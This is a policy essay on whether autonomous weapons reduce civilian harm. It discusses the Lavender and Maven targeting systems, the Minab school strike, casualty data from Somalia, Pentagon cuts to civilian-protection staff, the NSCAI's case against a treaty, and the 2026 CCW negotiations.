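The most widely reported recent cases involve decision-support systems, so they are only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. The Israeli army reportedly used a program called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. According to Airwars, the program at one stage listed 37,000 potential targets based on apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing but "a stamp of approval". The Israeli army has denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

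If the source's account is accurate, human approval had become a formality, which would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on it to protect civilians.

In Iran, US forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the platform's help in the first 24 hours of the war, and 13,000 within a month. On the first day, 28 February 2026, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) reported that early Pentagon findings attributed the strike to a US "targeting error".

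Bloomberg later obtained a fuller account from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) relays more detail from the US coverage. Intelligence files had marked the site as military years earlier, but satellite images from 2018 showed bright walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noted the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

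None of this establishes that AI caused the strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, but the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The review might settle the matter. Lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but in October officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections (DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026).

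The case still matters for autonomous weapons, because a weapon that took its targets from the same database would have inherited the same mistake.

### Safer strikes, but more of them

Total civilian casualties can rise even when each strike becomes safer, if the number of strikes also grows. Suppose civilian casualties fall from two per strike to one, while the number of strikes rises from 100 to 300. Total casualties then rise from 200 to 300. The total would have fallen only if the force had carried out fewer than 200 strikes.

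Measuring harm per military result does not solve this problem. If the 300 strikes destroy three times as many targets, the force has halved the harm per target but still killed or injured 100 more civilians. The extra harm could be defended if the strikes ended the war sooner, but more strikes do not necessarily do that. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes on Iran, the United States had not won conclusively.

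The admiral who then ran the agency responsible for Maven said that the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and that a team of 20 using it had outperformed a cell of 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Airwars reported. According to an Airwars analysis in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, the United States and Israel said they had hit more targets in their first 100 hours in Iran than the US-led coalition hit in its first six months against Islamic State. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that such speed and scale can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible, and argues that attackers who choose to save time in this way must still take them.

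Casualty data are available for Somalia, though they don't provide a clean test. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars records to compare the two years before Maven's computer vision arrived there, in December 2017, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, which cover alleged US strikes and the minimum number of civilians killed.

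| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. On that basis, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes and about 19 from the rise in deaths per strike.

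Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm, but these figures cannot show that it increased harm either. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes by designating part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The public also does not know which strikes used AI.

Crude ratios can also make the technology look better than it is. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites a count of more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the Iran war. Dividing that by the 13,000 targets of the first month gives about 0.13 deaths per target, a third of the earlier figure for Somalia. But the death toll and the target count may not cover the same period, and bombing a state's military installations is very different from hunting militants in villages.

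### Did policy cause the harm, or the machines?

*A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote for the 2026 Geneva conference, notes that promoters of new weapons often promise more humane and precise warfare. In today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts, it finds "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of better outcomes for civilians. The paper gives no figures for this observation, which is about whole wars, and the same wars might have been worse with older weapons. The observation does count against the assumption that civilians automatically benefit as technology improves.

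Defenders of the technology can reply that policy and intent caused the devastation. Governments decide how many civilian deaths to accept, how sure an officer must be before attacking and how quickly staff must work. Much of the evidence supports them. The rules in Somalia changed before the death toll rose, and former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in Iran largely performed as programmed, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. In its work on drones, CNA also traced the harm to the organisation around the weapon.

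However, the reply also weakens the US argument, because it implies that whether a precise weapon protects civilians depends on policy. The 2018 paper assumed that commanders would use better information and extra time to be more careful, so the humanitarian benefit depends on institutions that make them do so. In 2018, CNA could cite a 2016 national policy on civilian casualties as a sign of long-term US commitment.

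Since 2025 the Pentagon has dismantled much of the system that supported that commitment. Under its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, launched in 2022, planners were supposed to map where civilians were in real time and analyse the risks in depth before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, broadened the categories of target and let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force, according to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Current and former officials told her that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm the following year.

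Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and that officials said the remaining staff could not investigate the Minab strike. Zhang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command, which oversees the war in Iran, cut its own civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

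These cuts went against the advice of top commanders, who all told Hegseth in a 2025 poll that they wanted to keep the programme intact, Rose and Allam (2026) found in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. By August 2026 the department was considering restoring as many as half of the lost posts, according to Raw Story's *Hegseth's swagger meets a reckoning as Pentagon moves to unwind 'pugnacious' purge* (2026). In September, though, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting of a multinational civilian-protection group it had co-founded, Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

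The cuts make it hard to rely on US policy to deliver the benefit, but they do not refute the claim that the technology could help, because another government could rebuild these offices and use autonomous weapons more carefully. The cuts also make the benefit harder to measure. Turse reported that the Center scrapped a database of civilian-harm records while developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Researchers would need such records to compare autonomous weapons with human-directed ones.

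## Do the possible benefits justify opposing a ban?

The possible benefits are a good reason to keep some autonomous weapons lawful, but they do not justify opposing every new legal limit. The Red Cross and others want a treaty that would prohibit the kinds they consider most dangerous and restrict the rest, and most of the examples in the 2018 US paper would still be allowed under it. The main US reasons for resisting a treaty are strategic and do not depend on whether autonomous weapons reduce civilian harm.

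### From possible benefits to opposing a ban

The United States ended its 2018 working paper by calling on states to encourage innovation that furthers the CCW's purposes, instead of trying to stigmatise or ban the technology. That conclusion needs more support, because autonomous weapons may reduce civilian deaths when careful forces use them but increase them when careless forces do. Suppose the weapons let careful forces save 1,000 civilians, while careless forces kill an extra 1,500. A ban that everyone obeyed would save 500 lives on balance. If only the careful forces obeyed it, 1,000 more civilians would die than without a ban, and the extra 1,500 deaths would still occur. The humanitarian case against a ban therefore depends heavily on who would comply.

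### The commission's reasons

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) addressed that question in its March 2021 final report to Congress. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners judged that forces can lawfully use properly designed and tested autonomous weapons as long as a human commander or operator authorises their use. Once someone has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can complete it without approval for each step. A weapon that spends a long time in a city may need fresh authorisation more often than one operating underwater or in space, where conditions are more predictable and fewer people are present.

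The commission gave two humanitarian reasons for allowing this. It said better target recognition could reduce misidentification, which it called the leading cause of inadvertent attacks, citing CNA's finding on Afghanistan. It also warned that if a person had to authorise every step, commanders might turn to less precise, unguided weapons. That is a reasonable warning about badly designed rules, although the commission gave no example of commanders doing this.

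The commissioners expected the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons lawfully, partly because of its record of limiting civilian casualties and learning from mistakes. The Pentagon has cut civilian-protection staff since 2025, which weakens that reason.

NSCAI gave different reasons for opposing a treaty. It argued that states had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and that a broad one might constrain weapons the United States already had. Nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the weapons' code at short notice, which governments would refuse. Russia and China would probably not keep their promises, so a treaty would mainly put pressure on countries that obey the law. If allies joined while the United States stayed out, allied and American forces would find it harder to fight together.

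The commission concluded that the "practical and strategic problems" outweighed a treaty's possible benefits for the United States and its allies and partners. That is a judgement about national interest, and none of the reasons given is that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

During public discussion of the draft report in January 2021, Robert Work, the commission's vice-chair and a former deputy secretary of defense, said he expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people do in battle. He called it a "moral imperative" at least to pursue that hypothesis (Dastin and Dave, 2021, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*). This was a cautious claim, because governments can investigate the hypothesis without fielding the weapons. A treaty that prohibited only deployment and use would still allow the research.

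Work had been less cautious in 2019, when he told Breaking Defense that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was willing to accept more civilian casualties "on the off chance" that the weapon it feared would someday exist. He was assuming that autonomous weapons would reduce civilian casualties, which he later called a hypothesis.

### Would a ban work?

Defining LAWS looks like less of a problem than it did in 2021. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that in November 2024 the expert group provisionally agreed on a description based on a system's ability to identify or select targets and engage them. The Pentagon's own definition is also clear enough for officials to decide which weapons need senior review. But a treaty needs more precision than an internal policy, since no single government can settle doubtful cases. In March 2026 the chair of the Geneva talks still called the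 description one of the more firmly debated parts of the draft, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

Verification is a harder problem. A drone's classification can depend on its software and its crew's tactics, so an inspector could learn little from looking at it. However, states have accepted other rules of war without inspections, including the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. The commission itself urged Washington to seek pledges from Russia and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and said such pledges could be stabilising even though nobody could verify them. But the nuclear pledge would only restate existing US policy, while a ban on autonomous weapons would require the United States to give something up.

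The commission's most serious objection is its doubt that Russia and China would comply with a ban. It noted that neither had published anything equivalent to Directive 3000.09, that Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria, and that a Chinese manufacturer advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. If such states ignored a ban, the careful forces in the example above would give up their weapons without preventing those states from using theirs.

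The same evidence also weakens the humanitarian argument. If rival powers are likely to field unsafe autonomous weapons, the technology's overall effect on civilians could be bad even if US weapons work well. The commission recognised part of this danger, warning that competition could push states to field untested systems and that unchecked use could escalate conflicts. In place of a ban, NSCAI recommended that the United States should:

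- affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China;
- discuss the risk of accidental escalation with both countries, perhaps leading to an agreement on incidents modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet one for encounters at sea;
- develop standards with allies for building, testing and using the weapons;
- develop ways to verify future agreements, such as tamper-proof operating records that inspectors could spot-check;
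- fund research on keeping the technology from spreading, including features that stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming a weapon.

These measures are compatible with a treaty, and the work on verification would make one easier to enforce. The commission also left open the possibility of regulating specific types of technology once states could verify an agreement.

Its concern about alliances has become more pressing. In 2021 it noted that no country with a US mutual-defence agreement supported a treaty banning LAWS. By November 2026 Belgium, a NATO member, was among seven countries proposing negotiations on binding rules. But such differences are manageable. Britain, France and Germany remain US military partners even though they belong to the treaty banning cluster munitions, which the United States has not joined.

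### Rules for some weapons and not others

The commission argued against a global prohibition, but many supporters of a treaty want something narrower. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would require human supervision of the rest and limit their targets, where and how long they operate, and the situations in which forces use them. In August 2026 the ICRC published a working paper on what a treaty should contain.

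*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants similar prohibitions, which would cover weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice". Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) called for a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and for a duty to keep that control over the use of force.

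Under the Red Cross proposal, armed forces could still use C-RAM against incoming shells and clear naval mines with autonomous systems, so the benefits of those systems are not a reason to oppose the proposed prohibitions. *Adding AI to autonomous weapons*, a legal reply to the commission published by Just Security, used Work's phrase and suggested instead that the "moral imperative" may be to exclude weapons that target humans directly.

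The best US answer is that a rule against autonomous weapons that target people would apply where human error causes much of the harm to civilians. The soldiers in Kunar who mistook girls cutting grass for fighters were trying to identify people, and a machine that did this better could save lives. A treaty that permanently prohibited such machines would deny civilians that benefit even if the technology eventually worked.

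But armed forces could get much of that benefit without letting a machine start an attack. Software could warn a crew that the figures on a ridge are probably children, or block a shot until someone checks again, and the proposed prohibitions would not cover such software. A ban would lead to more deaths only where an autonomous weapon would have done better than people using the best available software, and nobody has shown that autonomous weapons do better in attacks on people.

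A treaty would still have to settle difficult cases. A weapon that targets tanks also kills their crews, and one that targets pickup trucks may in practice be targeting the men inside. Türk's wording could cover both weapons unless negotiators defined its limits clearly. The United States has good reason to argue over the drafting, but these cases do not show that workable limits are impossible.

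### Who is responsible for a machine's mistake?

Critics also argue that existing law could leave nobody answerable for some deaths. An operator who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon against civilians commits a war crime. Responsibility is harder to assign when a lawful launch leads to an attack that nobody intended or could have foreseen. Criminal liability generally requires intent or another blameworthy state of mind, so a court might convict no one even if programmers, testers, officials and commanders all contributed to the failure.

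The commission replied that a human can and should answer for the development, testing, use and behaviour of every autonomous weapon. In a note, it called the commander "clearly accountable" when a properly designed and tested system correctly carries out the commander's intent. For other cases, where accountability is harder to assign, the commission said states must test weapons properly and set rules that ensure individual accountability, but it did not explain whom to blame when a weapon passes its tests and still fails.

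The accountability gap also exists when humans decide whom to attack, since soldiers who kill civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake generally commit no crime. A state remains responsible for its forces' violations whatever weapon they use, and the automatic logs that US officials suggested in 2019 might make those violations easier to investigate. The accountability problem is therefore a stronger argument for specific duties, such as testing, record-keeping and naming a responsible commander, than for banning all autonomous weapons.

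Existing law does not impose all these duties on every state. For instance, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires many states to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, as Human Rights Watch noted in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026). The United States is not a party to it and requires reviews through its own policy. A treaty could oblige every member to do what Directive 3000.09 requires of the Pentagon. This would address, at least on paper, the commission's complaint that rivals lack rigorous procedures, but the doubts about verification and Russian and Chinese compliance would remain.

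### Human dignity

Another objection would apply even if the weapons proved safer. Its proponents argue that a machine that selects a person to kill treats a human life as data, and that the person dies without any human having considered whether they should. Just Security points out that software has no moral agency, and opinion surveys suggest that most people think an algorithm should not decide who lives or dies.

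Defenders can reply that soldiers already kill impersonally. A gunner shelling a distant road does not consider each victim, and a family bombed by mistake gains little from knowing that a person chose the target. A person also still decides to launch an autonomous weapon. If human soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and a machine would kill eight, opposing the machine on grounds of dignity means accepting two more deaths so that a person chooses the targets.

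Casualty figures cannot settle this disagreement because it is about values. Some people will think the two lives obviously matter more. Others will say that people have a claim not to be killed by a process incapable of mercy, and that states should respect that claim even when violating it would bring some benefit, as they do when they refuse to torture prisoners for useful information. A person can also hesitate or refuse, as the pilots in Uruzgan did when they saw brightly coloured clothes.

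So far, though, no one has to make that trade, because the two saved lives are hypothetical. Until there is good evidence of a benefit, respecting the dignity objection sacrifices little. The objection also applies only to weapons that kill people, so it is not a reason to prohibit a gun that shoots down mortar rounds.

### The argument in Geneva

The US argument had its clearest diplomatic success in 2019, when the expert group adopted eleven guiding principles. Principle (h) asks states to consider using emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems to uphold compliance with international humanitarian law. A year later, US diplomats told the group that the principle "recognizes" that the technologies can do this (United States, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, 2020). That overstates what the group agreed, since a government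 can consider using a technology without accepting that it works. The diplomats also described obtaining the technologies' benefits as one of the main humanitarian challenges the group faced.

With several other countries, the United States proposed draft articles on what IHL already prohibits and requires. In its 2024 submission to the UN, it said that IHL provides the necessary framework and that states should spell out how that law applies to these weapons. It objects to new obligations, above all a fixed standard of human control.

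That objection dominated the US position in March 2026. More than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis published by the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which keeps to the flexible standard in the Pentagon directive.

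The alternative wording is a weaker requirement than "control". A commander can show good faith and care when launching a weapon and still have no way to stop it afterwards, whereas "control" suggests some continuing ability to direct or limit what the weapon does. US delegates said that existing law does not require such control. According to the peace organisation WILPF, Pakistan replied that whether the words already appear in international humanitarian law is the wrong test.

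US delegates were still claiming humanitarian benefits in 2025, but the claim is hard to find in accounts of the 2026 talks. The Lieber Institute analysis lists three arguments that recur in US statements: existing law already demands human judgement, fixed standards would hamper forces whose enemies aren't bound by them, and people remain accountable throughout. None of the three is that autonomous weapons would spare civilians. This suggests that US opposition to a treaty no longer depends on that claim, though the United States may not have dropped it. President Trump's June memorandum made a version of it for military AI.

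The expert group reached consensus on a non-binding text in September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Washington had sought flexibility in the passages on human judgement, according to a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat, *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026). Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, said states had "substantially diluted" three years of work in the last hours. Even so, the text gave treaty supporters something to build on at the CCW's Review Conference in November.

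### The November 2026 conference

Before the conference opened, most of the convention's 128 members supported negotiating binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed negotiations, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to Le Poidevin (2026) in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*.

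The conference ran past its Friday deadline into the early hours of 21 November. The most detailed account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. He describes both countries gradually weakening the text through the week. A mandate to negotiate a "protocol", a binding addition to the CCW, became a mandate for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. states were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by 3.30 a.m. the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

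The final decision gives states two more years, until 2028, to "elaborate" a possible accord, but does not commit them to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The same story reports that advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. The result still suits the United States, which prefers national guidelines and keeps its veto because the new talks also work by consensus.

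States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Løvold argues that they will now have to. The United States and Russia could refuse to join, but if Belgium or other US allies joined, Washington would face the split among its partners that the commission warned about in 2021.
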